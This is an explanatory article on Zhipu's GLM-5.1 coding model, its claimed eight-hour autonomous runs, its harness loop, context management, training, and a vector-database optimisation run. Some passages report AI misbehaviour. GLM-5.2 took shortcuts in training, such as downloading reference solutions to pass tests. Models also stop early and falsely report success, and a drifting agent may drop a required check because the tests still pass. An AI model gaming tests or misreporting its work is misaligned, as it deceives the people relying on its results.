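# GLM-5.1's eight-hour autonomous work and its strategy-revising loop

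## The release and what Zhipu claimed

GLM-5.1 is a large language model, mainly for programming, that the Chinese company Zhipu released on 7 April 2026. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, said the model could work alone on one task for eight hours, testing its own results and changing its approach when progress stalled. According to VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?*, the company listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in early 2026. VentureBeat put its market capitalisation at $52.83 billion.

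Zhipu released the model with open weights, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from Hugging Face and ModelScope. The MIT licence allows commercial use and modification with almost no conditions. Few people can run the model on their own machines because the download is 1.51 terabytes, as Willison noted in *GLM-5.1* (2026) on the day of release. Everyone else uses it through Zhipu's API, the paid interface for other programs, or through the GLM Coding Plan, the company's subscription for programmers.

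GLM-5.1 is a follow-up to GLM-5, which came out in February 2026. Willison notes that the two models are the same size and share one technical paper. Reported parameter counts range from 744 to 754 billion, and Zhipu's own repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), lists 744 billion for both. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, Zhipu published no separate technical report for GLM-5.1. Zhipu said it had optimised the model for coding by agents but did not say how, so the improvement on long tasks presumably comes from training it has not described. API prices rose by roughly 40 per cent.

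Zhipu has since launched three successors to GLM-5.1, the model behind the eight-hour claim. GLM-5.2 arrived in June, again under the MIT licence; NVIDIA (2026), which hosts a copy, dates the weights to 16 June. GLM-5.3 followed in mid-August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Its download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists its own licence instead of the MIT one. GLM-5.4 reached Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), and the API on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that Zhipu planned to release those weights too, but had not done so when it opened the model to subscribers.

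### The terms, on a small task

Suppose a programmer has a script that takes 20 seconds to remove duplicates from a file of 20,000 addresses. The programmer asks GLM-5.1 to make the script faster and goes to lunch.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or time a program. This software, the *harness*, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, runs the tools the model selects, and returns the results. Claude Code and OpenCode are two harnesses that work with GLM-5.1. The model might first output a request to open the script. Such a request is a *tool call*. The harness returns the script's text, which completes one *turn*. A turn can include several tool calls. In the next turn, the model calls a tool to time the script, and the harness returns a result of 20 seconds. A model that calls tools, reads the results and decides what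 to do next is an *agent*.

Now the agent rewrites part of the script, runs the tests to check that it still finds every duplicate, times it again at 17 seconds and picks the next thing to try. This cycle of changing, measuring and deciding is an *iteration*, and it usually takes more than one tool call. For Zhipu's demonstration of speeding up a database, VentureBeat reports 655 iterations and over 6,000 tool calls, or more than nine calls per iteration. So "hundreds of rounds" and "thousands of tool calls" can describe the same run.

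The request, the script, the test output and the model's own notes all have to fit into the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. GLM-5.1's context window holds 202,752 tokens (words or pieces of words). A job that runs over lunch will probably fit, but an overnight job may well exceed the limit, and the harness then has to shorten or drop some of the earlier material.

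The address script compares each address with every other, which makes about 200 million comparisons. By trimming the work in each comparison, the agent can cut the running time from 20 seconds to 17, then 15, then 14.6, but then it reaches a *plateau*, where more trimming gains almost nothing. The script needs a *structural change*, a switch to a different method. If it stores the addresses in a hash table, it can check in roughly one step whether an address is already stored. Then 20,000 lookups replace the 200 million comparisons, and the script finishes in a fraction of a second. The trimmed script is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it, though a much better solution exists.

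Switching methods can make results worse for a while. The new version might miss duplicates that differ only in capitalization and fail the tests until the agent fixes it. Zhipu reports such temporary dips in the database run and regards them as a sign of healthy search.

### Three minutes, thirty minutes, eight hours

Zhipu made its case most fully in *GLM-5.1 Open Source* (2026), which its official account published on the brokerage platform Futu on 8 April. It opens with a progression from 3-minute "vibe coding" to 30-minute "agentic engineering", and now to the 8-hour "long-horizon task".

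The first two phrases came from outside Zhipu. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025, for a style of programming in which a person describes what they want and accepts the model's code while barely reading it. "Agentic engineering" is a more serious term, used for professional engineers building software with agents. Zhipu titled its February 2026 paper *GLM-5: from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, and Willison, in *GLM-5* (2026), took this as the company taking a position on what to call such work. He had recently seen "agentic engineering" used elsewhere, most notably by Karpathy and the software engineer Addy Osmani. The April progression adds a third stage and three durations to the February title.

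Of Zhipu's three durations, only the eight hours comes with a run that anyone could inspect, though together they look like a trend. In that eight-hour run, Zhipu says, GLM-5.1 built a desktop environment. Zhipu also cites the leaderboard of METR, whose time-horizon measure counts the hours a human expert would need for a task, not the hours an agent spends on it. For the 3 minutes and 30 minutes, Zhipu gives no task, named model or sample of sessions, so these figures are probably best read as impressions of how long a programmer used to leave a model alone.

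The eight-hour figure varies slightly between sources. In the Futu text, Zhipu writes that the model can work for "over 8 hours", while VentureBeat and DeepLearning.AI both wrote "up to eight hours", which makes eight hours the maximum instead of the minimum. Lou, a leader at Zhipu whom VentureBeat quotes from X, gave a count in steps instead, with about 20 for agents at the end of 2025 and 1,700 for GLM-5.1. Lou did not define a step. Zhipu counted a little over 1,200 steps in the desktop run.

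Lou's better point was that the open-source community could verify the model's working time "with their own hands", which is a real advantage of open weights, at least for people with the hardware. But at launch, Zhipu had run all three of its demonstrations internally and no independent evaluations existed yet, as The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* noted.

### What was wrong with earlier models

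Zhipu writes in the Futu text that keeping a model running for eight hours "is not difficult"; the hard part is keeping its work effective in the eighth hour. On the repository page, it says that earlier models, including GLM-5, run out of techniques early. They apply familiar ones, gain quickly and then plateau, and "giving them more time doesn't help". Zhipu adds on Futu that the older models kept retrying known methods after these stopped producing gains, and that it aimed to overcome this in training GLM-5.1.

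On the same repository page, Zhipu calls GLM-5 "purpose-built" for long-horizon agentic tasks, citing a vending-machine business that the model ran for one simulated year, but also uses it as an example of a model that more time does not help. Both descriptions can be right, since running a shop for a year requires steady planning but not necessarily new methods. The label "long-horizon" covers both kinds of work, so it isn't very informative.

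The diagnosis is also only one possible explanation of a plateau. The task may have no room left for improvement, or the early results may have fallen out of the context window and the agent may be repeating itself. Showing that the model's repertoire causes the plateau would require testing an older and a newer model on the same task, in the same harness and with the same budget, to see whether one stops gaining well before the other. Zhipu's comparison on GPU kernels, the small programs that do a graphics chip's calculations, comes closest to this design.

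### Four claims in one

The announcement runs together several claims that could each be true or false without the others:

1. **Run length:** GLM-5.1 works on a single task for eight hours without human help.
2. **Sustained improvement:** the work keeps getting better during those hours.
3. **Change of strategy:** the model drops a method that has stopped paying and adopts a different one, on its own initiative.
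4. **Finished work:** what comes out at the end is complete engineering work that someone could use.

Run length is the easiest claim to establish and the least informative. A harness that responds to every stop with an instruction to continue could keep a much weaker model running for eight hours. Zhipu's own demonstrations also vary in length. It reports exactly eight hours for the desktop and more than 24 for the kernel work, and on Futu it gives no clock time for the database.

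Showing sustained improvement requires scores from many points in the run. Zhipu's boldest wording is on the repository page: "The longer it runs, the better the result." This can't be literally true, because every task has a ceiling; a script that already finishes in a millisecond can't get much faster. The claim worth testing is the more careful one Zhipu makes on Futu, that GLM-5.1 extends the window in which optimisation stays effective, meaning that it plateaus later than GLM-5 did.

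To show that GLM-5.1 revises its own strategy, Zhipu has to show that structural changes occur and that the model initiates them. The second is harder to establish because a prompt or harness can also suggest a new direction. DeepLearning.AI wrote in a subtitle that GLM-5.1 may change its approach "hundreds of times" before it delivers, but according to The Decoder, Zhipu identified six structural changes in more than 600 iterations of the database run. Six is the relevant number because most of the other iterations were tuning, and changing methods hundreds of times in one night would leave too little time to test each one.

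Zhipu also promises "complete, engineering-grade results" and says the desktop is equivalent to a week's work by a team of four developers, but it does not explain how it arrived at that estimate. Long runs can produce a lot of bad code. The Decoder gives an example from early 2026, when Cursor had hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spend a week building a web browser. They wrote over three million lines of code, which The Decoder called nearly unmaintainable. The Software Improvement Group analysed the result and placed it in the bottom five per cent of all the software systems it had evaluated.

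### The limits Zhipu named

Zhipu was fairly open about what remained unsolved, and its list of difficulties reads like a set of qualifications to its own claims.

Zhipu wants the model to leave local optima earlier, which is an admission that GLM-5.1, although it does change strategy, still spends too long tuning a method that no longer yields improvements. In a run with no fixed budget, the delay only adds time and expense. With a limit on turns, it could determine the result, because the agent may run out of turns before it tries the hash table.

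Another problem on the list is staying consistent over thousands of tool calls. An agent may forget why it rejected an idea 2,000 calls ago and try it again, or break something it got right in the first hour. Zhipu also mentions "context anxiety", which it does not define. Developers generally use the phrase for a model's tendency to rush or stop early when it seems to be running out of context window. Either problem would reduce the sustained improvement that Zhipu claims.

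Zhipu gives most weight to the difficulty of self-assessment when there is no number to measure. The address script can be timed and tested, so the agent can find out within seconds whether a change helped. The database and kernel tasks also produce a figure after each attempt. There is no such figure for a desktop environment, whose quality depends on how complete its functions are, how consistent it looks and how well it responds to a user. GLM-5.1 had to judge these by reviewing its own output and deciding what was still missing. Zhipu says that this task gave the weakest feedback of the three and marks the direction most in need of a breakthrough. It is also the only one of the three for which Zhipu reports an eight-hour run.

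## How the model and its harness keep a task going

On a long task, GLM-5.1 repeats what VentureBeat calls an "experiment, analyze, and optimize loop". The pseudocode below reconstructs the loop from published accounts of the three demonstrations. The notes on the right show what controls each step.

```
best  = starting code
notes = empty

while budget remains:                      # harness
    plan  = choose what to try next        # model
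    draft = edit best according to plan    # model writes, harness applies
    build and test draft                   # model asks, harness runs
    repair draft if it fails               # model
    score = measure draft                  # model says when, harness measures
    if score beats best and rules hold:
        best = draft                       # model or harness
    add plan and score to notes            # model or harness
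    if recent gains are worthwhile:
        next: tune the same method         # model
    else:
        next: make a structural change     # model, unless a prompt asks for it
    if model reports it is finished:
        stop, or send it back to work      # harness
```

The address script's score is its running time, and the rule is that it must still find every duplicate. Whoever sets the task fixes both before the run starts. In the database run, a version counted only if its searches stayed above a set accuracy. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.1 decided when to submit a new version in that run and what to try next. Zhipu decided how long the model could work, with no limit for the database and 1,200 turns per problem for the GPU kernels.

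Comparing each draft with the best version so far can decide whether a structural change is kept. The trimmed script takes 14.6 seconds, while a first hash-table version might take 25. If the harness discards every draft that doesn't beat the best, the agent goes back to trimming after one bad measurement. It can avoid this by repairing the new version before submitting it, or by keeping the slower draft in a separate folder and returning to it later. The database run used about nine tool calls per iteration, which leaves some room for repairs.

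The harness probably matters most in determining when the model stops. In a talk transcribed in Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, Zixuan Li, who oversees model releases at Zhipu, said that a model asked to optimise something often stops very early and reports success. Zhipu kept the desktop task going with a loop that sent GLM-5.1 back to its own output after each round, and the model wrote the to-do list. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* describes the model as cycling "until it judges the task to be complete", which would mean that the model also decides when to stop. Both accounts can be true, since the demonstrations did not all use the same set-up.

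Li also showed a slide of things a person can do to help models that are weak at long tasks. If the goal drifts, they can give the model a checklist and have it reread the goal every few steps. If errors accumulate, they can force a check after each meaningful step. If the model can't change direction, they can ask it whether to "continue, revise, or abandon the current plan". A harness can do these things too, by inserting the question automatically every twenty iterations, and the "else" branch in the pseudocode then depends on the harness as well as the model.

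### Training on software that has tests

A harness can prompt the model for a new plan, but the quality of that plan depends on the model's training. GLM-5.1 has no technical report of its own, so the closest account of its training is the GLM-5 paper. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the two models' configuration files, which list dimensions such as the number of layers and the size of the context window, are identical apart from a software version field. The architecture described below therefore applies to GLM-5.1 too. The files contain nothing about training, but it is fairly safe to infer that Zhipu trained GLM-5.1 in the same way, because it is such a close follow-up.

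For GLM-5, Zhipu collected bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. It then built a working copy of each project in which a program can run the tests. This produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. Each environment has some tests that fail until someone solves the problem and others that already pass and must keep passing. Zhipu also added several thousand terminal tasks, which language models drafted and other agents checked.

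The model learned from these environments by *reinforcement learning*. It attempts a task several times, the tests grade each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Zhipu grades on a curve, by comparing each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. The passing attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

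This is a coarse signal for teaching a model when to change strategy. If an agent wastes an hour on trimming, then switches to a hash table and passes, the formula gives the wasted hour and the switch the same credit. A pass-or-fail test also doesn't reward improving a solution that already passes.

The training stage before reinforcement learning bears more directly on self-correction. In that stage, Zhipu trained GLM-5 to imitate recorded agent runs. It left the mistakes in the recordings but excluded them from the training loss, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

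Zhipu also reported a weakness in GLM-5 that GLM-5.1 looks designed to fix. It split code contributions of 3 to 15 commits (saved changes) from public projects into chains of tasks, where the agent's solution to one task became the starting point for the next. GLM-5 solved 52.3 per cent of the tasks in these chains, against 43.0 for its predecessor GLM-4.7 and 61.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. On separate server-side programming tasks, GLM-5 and Opus were almost level, at 25.8 and 26.9 per cent. Zhipu attributes the weakness to compounding errors, since a poor edit in one task can silently break the tests of a later one. It named "long-context consistency and long-horizon self-correction" as areas of continuing research. GLM-5.1 may well be the first product of that research, but Zhipu has not confirmed it.

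In the Conffab talk, Li also said that training a model for long tasks requires realistic tasks and robust evaluations. His example was FrontierSWE, a benchmark whose categories include making existing software faster, and he added that Zhipu has "something like that". If Zhipu trained GLM-5.1 on tasks where it had to raise a score rather than pass a test, that would help explain why the model keeps optimising for longer. Li did not say which model was trained on such tasks.

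Training against a score also teaches a model to get the score without doing the task as intended. For instance, a coding agent can pass a test by downloading the reference solution from GitHub. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 took such shortcuts during training more often than GLM-5.1 did. Zhipu responded with a filter that flagged suspicious tool calls and a second language model that judged them. Blocked calls returned dummy data so that training could continue. The "measure" line of the loop has the same weakness, because an agent working toward a flawed score has eight hours to find the flaw.

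### Why long attempts hold up training

Long tasks can also leave hardware idle during training. In ordinary, synchronous training, the model generates a whole group of attempts before it learns from them and starts the next group. If 31 of 32 attempts finish in ten minutes and the last takes two hours, most of the hardware sits idle for an hour and fifty minutes. The idle time grows with the spread in attempt lengths, which is large for agents that work for hours.

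Zhipu trained GLM-5 with generation and learning on separate groups of GPUs. One group generates attempts at tasks continuously and, whenever enough have finished, sends a batch to the other group, which updates the model. The second group sends the new parameters back at regular intervals, while slower attempts keep running. According to the GLM-5 paper, the system can run more than 1,000 attempts at once.

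The price is that the model can change during an attempt. A two-hour attempt may start under one version and finish under the fifth, and the training formula assumes that the model being updated is roughly the one that made the choices. Zhipu handles this token by token. For each token it stores the probability that the model gave it at the time, and later divides the current model's probability by the stored one:

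ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability when generated

Training weights each token by this ratio and ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed band around 1. For example, if a token had a probability of 0.2 when the model produced it and has 0.5 now, its ratio is 2.5, so a band from 0.8 to 1.3 would exclude it. Zhipu also discards whole attempts if their oldest part comes from a model version too many updates old, or if they failed because the test environment crashed.

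The rule against old versions is poorly suited to eight-hour runs, because a longer attempt spans more updates and Zhipu is more likely to discard it. A high enough age limit would avoid this, but Zhipu doesn't say what the limit is. GLM-5.1 may never have learned from a complete eight-hour attempt, and its behaviour in hour eight may carry over from practice on much shorter ones.

### Reading a full context window

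Late in a long run, the agent has a long history to take into account at each step. A language model does this through *attention*, which lets each new token draw on earlier ones. In standard attention, every token attends to all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. A full context window of 202,752 tokens contains about 20 billion pairs of tokens to process in each layer of the model.

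GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A small component, the indexer, quickly scores every earlier token for relevance. The full attention calculation then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about one per cent of a full context window. Zhipu says this reduces attention work by 1.5 to 2 times for long texts. The reduction is far less than a hundredfold partly because the indexer still has to score every earlier token.

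Zhipu calls the method "lossless by construction" because it deletes nothing and can still select any earlier token. In Zhipu's own tests with texts of about 128,000 tokens, however, the sparse version of the base model matched or beat the standard version on three benchmarks but scored lower on HotpotQA, 63.0 against 66.3. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents, and an agent does something similar when it has to connect a failed experiment with a hint in an old error message. The drop is small, though, and Zhipu found no overall difference after training both versions further.

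Sparse attention makes a full window cheaper to use. It does nothing to make the window bigger.

### Thirty-three tokens per call

If the database run's roughly 6,000 tool calls all had to fit in a 200,000-token window, each could use only about 33 tokens, or roughly 25 English words. A single compiler error is often longer than that. At a more realistic 1,500 tokens per call for the model's reasoning, the command and the output, the window would be full after about 135 calls. The whole run would use about nine million tokens, enough to fill the window 44 times. GLM-5.2's million-token window would allow about 167 tokens per call, which is still too few.

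Zhipu trained GLM-5 to keep its earlier reasoning in the context window from turn to turn in coding work, instead of working it out again each time. The company calls this "preserved thinking" and recommends it for long tasks because it reduces inconsistencies, but it uses up tokens faster and so leaves less room in the window.

For most of an eight-hour run, the agent cannot see most of what it has done. The model or its harness has to shorten the history, drop it or store it elsewhere, and each method loses different information.

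| Method | What happens to old material | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | The harness replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps the reasoning and commands | Exact timings, error messages and file contents |
| Reset | The harness deletes the history and starts again from the task | Everything not saved elsewhere, including which ideas failed |
| Summary, or compaction | A model writes a summary that takes the place of the history | Whatever the summary omits; its mistakes become part of the record |
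| Files | The agent saves code, scores and notes to disk and rereads them | Nothing outright, but the agent has to know that it should look |
| Sub-agents | A second agent does part of the job in its own window and returns a short answer | How the second agent reached the answer |

The GLM-5 paper reports an experiment with two of these methods, folding and resetting, on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that an agent answers by searching the web. Zhipu had noticed that accuracy fell considerably once the history passed about 100,000 tokens, half of what the window can hold. When the harness folded every tool result older than the last five rounds, GLM-5's score rose from 55.3 to 62.0 per cent. Zhipu then combined folding with a full reset whenever the history exceeded 32,000 tokens, and the score reached 75.9 per cent. That threshold, about a sixth of the window, was the best of those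 Zhipu tried.

This makes the size of the window look less important than what the harness puts in it. In his talk, Li likewise called it a misconception that a large context window makes long tasks easy, and said that the harness can make the model remember the goal and reflect. But a few minutes later he promised a much larger context window, which he called "a good way to improve the long horizon capabilities". *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the repository page, presents the million-token window as one of GLM-5.2's main advances.

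The BrowseComp result may not carry over to programming. A search agent can safely forget the many useless pages it reads, but an optimising agent needs its old timings to know what has already failed. Folding alone also could not fit the database run into the context window. Even if the harness removed every tool result and left only 100 tokens of reasoning and commands per call, 6,000 calls would take 600,000 tokens, three times the size of the window.

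Files suit this kind of work better. The best version of the code is already on disk, and a 50-token note for each of the 655 iterations ("tried sorting first, 15.2 seconds, slower") would total about 33,000 tokens. The agent could reread the entire log and still have five-sixths of its context window left.

A short history also costs less. The harness resends the history to the model at every turn, and Zhipu charges $0.26 per million tokens for text its servers have kept from the previous turn, against $1.40 for new text. If each of 6,000 calls were a turn with a full window, the input alone would cost about $312 at the lower rate and $1,680 at the higher one. Folding and summarising change the earlier text, so the servers generally have to read everything after the change again at full price. Doing either too often can therefore raise the cost, even though it frees space in the window.

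Zhipu has not disclosed which context management methods it used in the database and desktop runs. On BrowseComp, SemiAnalysis lists GLM-5.1 at 79.3 per cent with some form of context management and 68.0 without. For the later GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, it lists a reinforcement learning method for long tasks "with compaction", so those models were apparently trained to work from summaries. It is unclear whether GLM-5.1 was trained this way, which matters for the eight-hour claim because nearly all of a long run takes place after the first context window has filled up.

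### Context anxiety and strategy drift

Context anxiety is a model's tendency to take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it estimates that its context window is nearly full, whether or not it is. The company Cognition described it in September 2025, after rebuilding its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5, which consistently underestimated how much room it had left. Cognition responded by giving the model a window of a million tokens and letting it use only 200,000.

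Training is a plausible cause of this tendency to wrap up early. An attempt that runs out of context window before it finishes usually fails its tests, so reinforcement learning favours attempts that finish in time. This habit is useful within a single window, but it becomes a drawback when the harness can summarise the history and continue, because filling the window no longer ends the task.

An observer can't easily distinguish context anxiety from the false announcements of success that Li complained about. One test is to change only the number of remaining tokens that the harness reports. If the agent works longer when that number is higher, the displayed limit is causing it to stop early. If it stops at the same point regardless, it has probably misjudged its work.

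Strategy drift is slower, because the agent moves away from its goal or plan in small steps without ever deciding to. Suppose the summary of the address task reads "make the script fast and keep the tests passing". The original request was to find every duplicate, including those that differ in capitalisation, but no test covers that case. Three summaries later, the agent removes the capitalisation check because it slows the script and all the tests still pass without it. Unlike a structural change, which alters only the method, drift can alter the goal even when the method stays the same.

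A fixed score offers some protection against drift. The database benchmark still counts queries per second and rejects inaccurate results, even if the agent's notes become garbled. The desktop run had no such score, so a drift in the agent's idea of a good desktop would have distorted both the work and how it was measured. The obvious defence is to reread the original request every few steps, as Li suggests, and a harness can enforce this. Some users have reported that GLM-5.1 loses coherence in long sessions, but outsiders can seldom tell whether the cause is the model or the way the harness handles the history.

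### When an outer program forces the variety

An agent can also change strategy many times without the model ever deciding to. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, a conventional program runs a search that improves code against a score over many rounds. The program keeps a database of earlier versions and their scores. In each round it picks one version as the parent and a few others as inspiration, puts them into a prompt and asks a language model for an edit. It then runs and scores the edited version and adds it to the database. Each prompt starts afresh, so no long history builds up to fill the model's context window.

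The database also uses two ideas from evolutionary computing to select which programs to keep. It maintains several populations that mix only occasionally, so one early success can't take over all of them. It also groups programs by their features and keeps the best in each group, even if that program is poor overall.

The clumsy hash-table version takes 25 seconds, so a loop that keeps only the fastest program would discard it in favour of the trimmed script. A harness that stores the best program of each kind can select it as a parent twenty rounds later and prompt the model to improve it. After a few more edits, it runs in a fraction of a second. The record would show a long plateau followed by a major change of method, even though the model never concluded that trimming no longer helped.

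Some successors do more to encourage variety. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, compares each proposal with its archive and rejects those too similar to existing programs before spending time running them. If a model kept suggesting the same trim, its proposals would be rejected until it suggested something else.

Zhipu describes GLM-5.1's database run as a staircase, with stretches of tuning and then sudden rises. This shape is weak evidence that the model revised its strategy, because a plot of the best score so far can only stay level or go up, so almost any long search produces something like a staircase. The changes themselves are better evidence because they show that the model knew the methods and could make them work, but they don't show what prompted each change.

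DeepMind tried to separate what the models and the harness each contributed to AlphaEvolve. In one comparison it removed the evolving database, so the models always edited the same starting program. In another it used only a small language model. Both changes made the results worse, which suggests that the search needed both capable models and a program to organise them. The same is probably true of GLM-5.1's long runs.

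### How to tell the model from the harness

If GLM-5.1's tendency to change strategy comes from its parameters, anyone who downloads the model will also see it in Claude Code or in a homemade loop. If it comes from Zhipu's loop, they will have to build a similar loop, and might get comparable results using it with another model.

Zhipu says that GLM-5.1 itself initiated each of the six structural changes in the database run. The quickest way to check this would be for Zhipu to publish the messages that the harness sent just before each change. The claim would look sound if they contained only a score, but a message such as "progress has stalled, consider a different approach" would mean that the harness at least helped prompt the change.

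Comparing GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 under the same harness would be more informative. The two share an architecture, so any difference in their behaviour there would have to come from training. The kernel test is the closest to such a comparison. GLM-5 levelled off at a speedup of 2.6 times, while GLM-5.1 reached 3.6 times under the same limit on turns. Assuming that Zhipu gave both the same prompts and tools, the difference comes from the model. It may not come from changes of strategy, though, since better tuning or fewer broken drafts could have the same effect. The database comparison is less useful here because Claude Opus 4.6 had 50 turns and GLM-5.1 had no limit, so both the model and the turn limit differ.

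A proper experiment would run GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 on the same task, with the same number of tokens, in three harnesses. The first would be a bare loop that returned only the score. The second would also prompt the model every twenty iterations to decide whether to continue, revise or abandon its plan, and the third would run an evolutionary search. Programmers would count the structural changes in the code without knowing which model or harness had produced it. If GLM-5.1 changed its method in the bare loop and GLM-5 did not, the habit would come from the model rather than the harness. If both changed methods only when the harness prompted them or the search forced them to, Zhipu's explanation would be wrong. Each combination of model and harness would need several runs, because one lucky idea can determine the result of an optimisation task.

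A smaller version of this test needs only the saved files of one long run. A tester would go back to a plateau shortly before GLM-5.1 changed its method and copy the code, notes and history exactly as they stood. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 would then each continue from that point twenty times in the same bare loop. If GLM-5.1 abandons the old method in fifteen of its continuations and GLM-5 in two, training has made the difference. If both abandon it about equally often, something in the state of the run was already prompting the change, and GLM-5, which Zhipu describes as out of ideas, could have made it too.

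## The vector database run

In its first demonstration, Zhipu asked GLM-5.1 to write a program that finds similar items in a large collection, and to increase the number of searches the program could answer per second while staying accurate. Every version GLM-5.1 submitted received a score, so this run is the best available record of when the model changed its method and how much each change affected the score.

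### Nearest neighbours and recall

A vector database stores each item, such as a picture or a paragraph, as a list of numbers called a vector. Similar items have similar vectors, so the database can find items like a given one by searching for the nearest vectors. GLM-5.1 worked with SIFT-1M, a standard test collection in which each vector describes a small patch of an image. The collection contains one million vectors of 128 numbers each, 10,000 queries and the true 100 nearest neighbours of every query, according to the documentation of *opendata-vector*, a Rust library that uses the same data in its tests.

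To find out how near a stored vector x is to a query q, a program adds up the squared differences between their numbers:

distance² = (q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (q₁₂₈ − x₁₂₈)²

Doing this for every stored vector always finds the true neighbours, but it requires computing 128 million squared differences per query. Approximate search skips most of that work and sometimes misses a neighbour. *CRINN* (2025), an earlier project that used a language model to speed up this kind of search, describes this as "trading off a small amount of accuracy for significant speedup".

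Recall measures the accuracy that remains:

recall = true nearest neighbours found ÷ neighbours asked for

If a query asks for ten neighbours and the program finds nine of the true ten, its recall for that query is 90 per cent. In this task, a version counted only if its recall over the queries was at least 95 per cent. With ten neighbours per query, a program could miss 5,000 out of 100,000 and still qualify. (Ten is a guess, since VentureBeat reports the threshold without the number of neighbours.)

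Recall above the 95 per cent threshold doesn't raise the score. A version with 98 per cent recall can score higher by skipping more work and letting recall fall to just over 95 per cent, so a good part of the optimisation consists of giving up excess recall for speed.

### Fifty turns and six thousand tool calls

The task comes from VectorDBBench, an open-source coding challenge. The agent starts with a skeleton program in Rust, a language often used for fast software. The skeleton can receive requests over HTTP, but the functions that should store and search the vectors are empty. The agent fills them in, compiles and tests the program, and profiles it to find which parts take the most time.

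The standard test allows 50 turns. According to Zhipu, Claude Opus 4.6 held the best score under that limit, at 3,547 queries per second (QPS). *How GLM-5.1 Ran 6,000+ Tool Calls* (2026), a detailed account by the software company Lushbinary, presents the long run as a way to find out whether the limit was holding models back or they could not find further improvements.

Zhipu therefore removed the limit for GLM-5.1, so the model could make any number of tool calls in each iteration before submitting a version for scoring. Lushbinary writes that Zhipu built this loop with Claude Code, whereas *A Leap Forward for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a blog summary of the announcement, says only that Claude Code inspired it. Either way, the harness may have changed along with the limit. GLM-5.1 went through 655 iterations and over 6,000 tool calls, and its score rose from 3,108 to 21,472 QPS.

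Zhipu and the press describe this result both as a sixfold and as a 6.9-fold improvement. The two figures have different baselines:

21,472 ÷ 3,547 ≈ 6.1 (against the 50-turn record of Claude Opus 4.6)

21,472 ÷ 3,108 ≈ 6.9 (against GLM-5.1's own first delivered version)

The 6.9 figure measures GLM-5.1's improvement on its own program, starting from what Zhipu's documentation calls the "initial production version". The figure of 6 compares GLM-5.1 with Opus, but GLM-5.1 had about 120 times as many tool calls, assuming Opus made one call per turn.

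### From a full scan to clusters

For roughly the first 90 iterations, GLM-5.1's program compared each query with every vector in the collection. The model then switched to an inverted file index, or IVF. Before any queries arrive, an IVF program sorts the million vectors into clusters of similar ones and records the centre of each cluster. When a query comes in, the program compares it with the centres and searches only the closest clusters. The index serves roughly the same purpose as the hash table in the address script.

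Suppose there are 4,000 clusters of 250 vectors each, and the program searches 80 of them. (These numbers are invented but realistic.) It compares the query with 4,000 cluster centres and 20,000 stored vectors, so it makes 24,000 comparisons instead of a million.

In the same step, GLM-5.1 began to store the vectors in half precision. An ordinary floating-point number takes up four bytes and a half-precision number two, so the size of one vector fell by half:

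128 numbers × 4 bytes = 512 bytes

128 numbers × 2 bytes = 256 bytes

Processors can usually calculate faster than they fetch data from main memory, so halving the bytes a query reads can nearly halve its time. In the example, a query now reads about 5 megabytes of stored vectors, compared with 512 megabytes for the full scan.

The score only about doubled, to 6,400 QPS, even though the program made some forty times fewer comparisons. The search itself probably no longer took most of the time, and the next change supports this. GLM-5.1 had been splitting each query among several threads while also handling many queries at once. On a machine with 16 processor cores and 16 simultaneous queries, this could create 256 small pieces of work to hand out and collect. GLM-5.1 then gave each query a single thread, which left 16 pieces. According to Lushbinary, this raised the score to 10,400 QPS without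 changing which vectors the program looked at.

### Rough scores first, then finer ones

Near iteration 240, GLM-5.1 split the search into two stages. It made a second copy of the vectors with one byte per number, so each took up 128 bytes. The program scores all the vectors in the opened clusters with this rough copy and keeps a shortlist. It then recalculates the distances for the shortlist with the half-precision copy. With 200 vectors on the shortlist, the example query reads 2.6 megabytes in place of 5.1:

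20,000 × 128 bytes + 200 × 256 bytes ≈ 2.6 million bytes

The score reached 13,400 QPS.

SIFT-1M suits this trick unusually well because its values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which fit exactly into one byte, although the standard files use four bytes for each. If the benchmark passes the values on unchanged, a one-byte copy can keep all the information, and a program could skip the second stage. Lushbinary describes the one-byte stage as "coarse" and the half-precision stage as "accurate", so GLM-5.1 apparently treated its one-byte values as approximations and may have missed this shortcut. The trick would work less well on the vectors used in modern search systems, because neural networks produce them and they generally contain fractions.

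GLM-5.1 next shortened the shortlist, and the score rose to 15,500. By then, choosing the clusters had probably become a large part of the remaining work. If the 4,000 centres still take up 512 bytes each, the program reads about 2 megabytes to choose clusters, almost as much as it then reads from the clusters.

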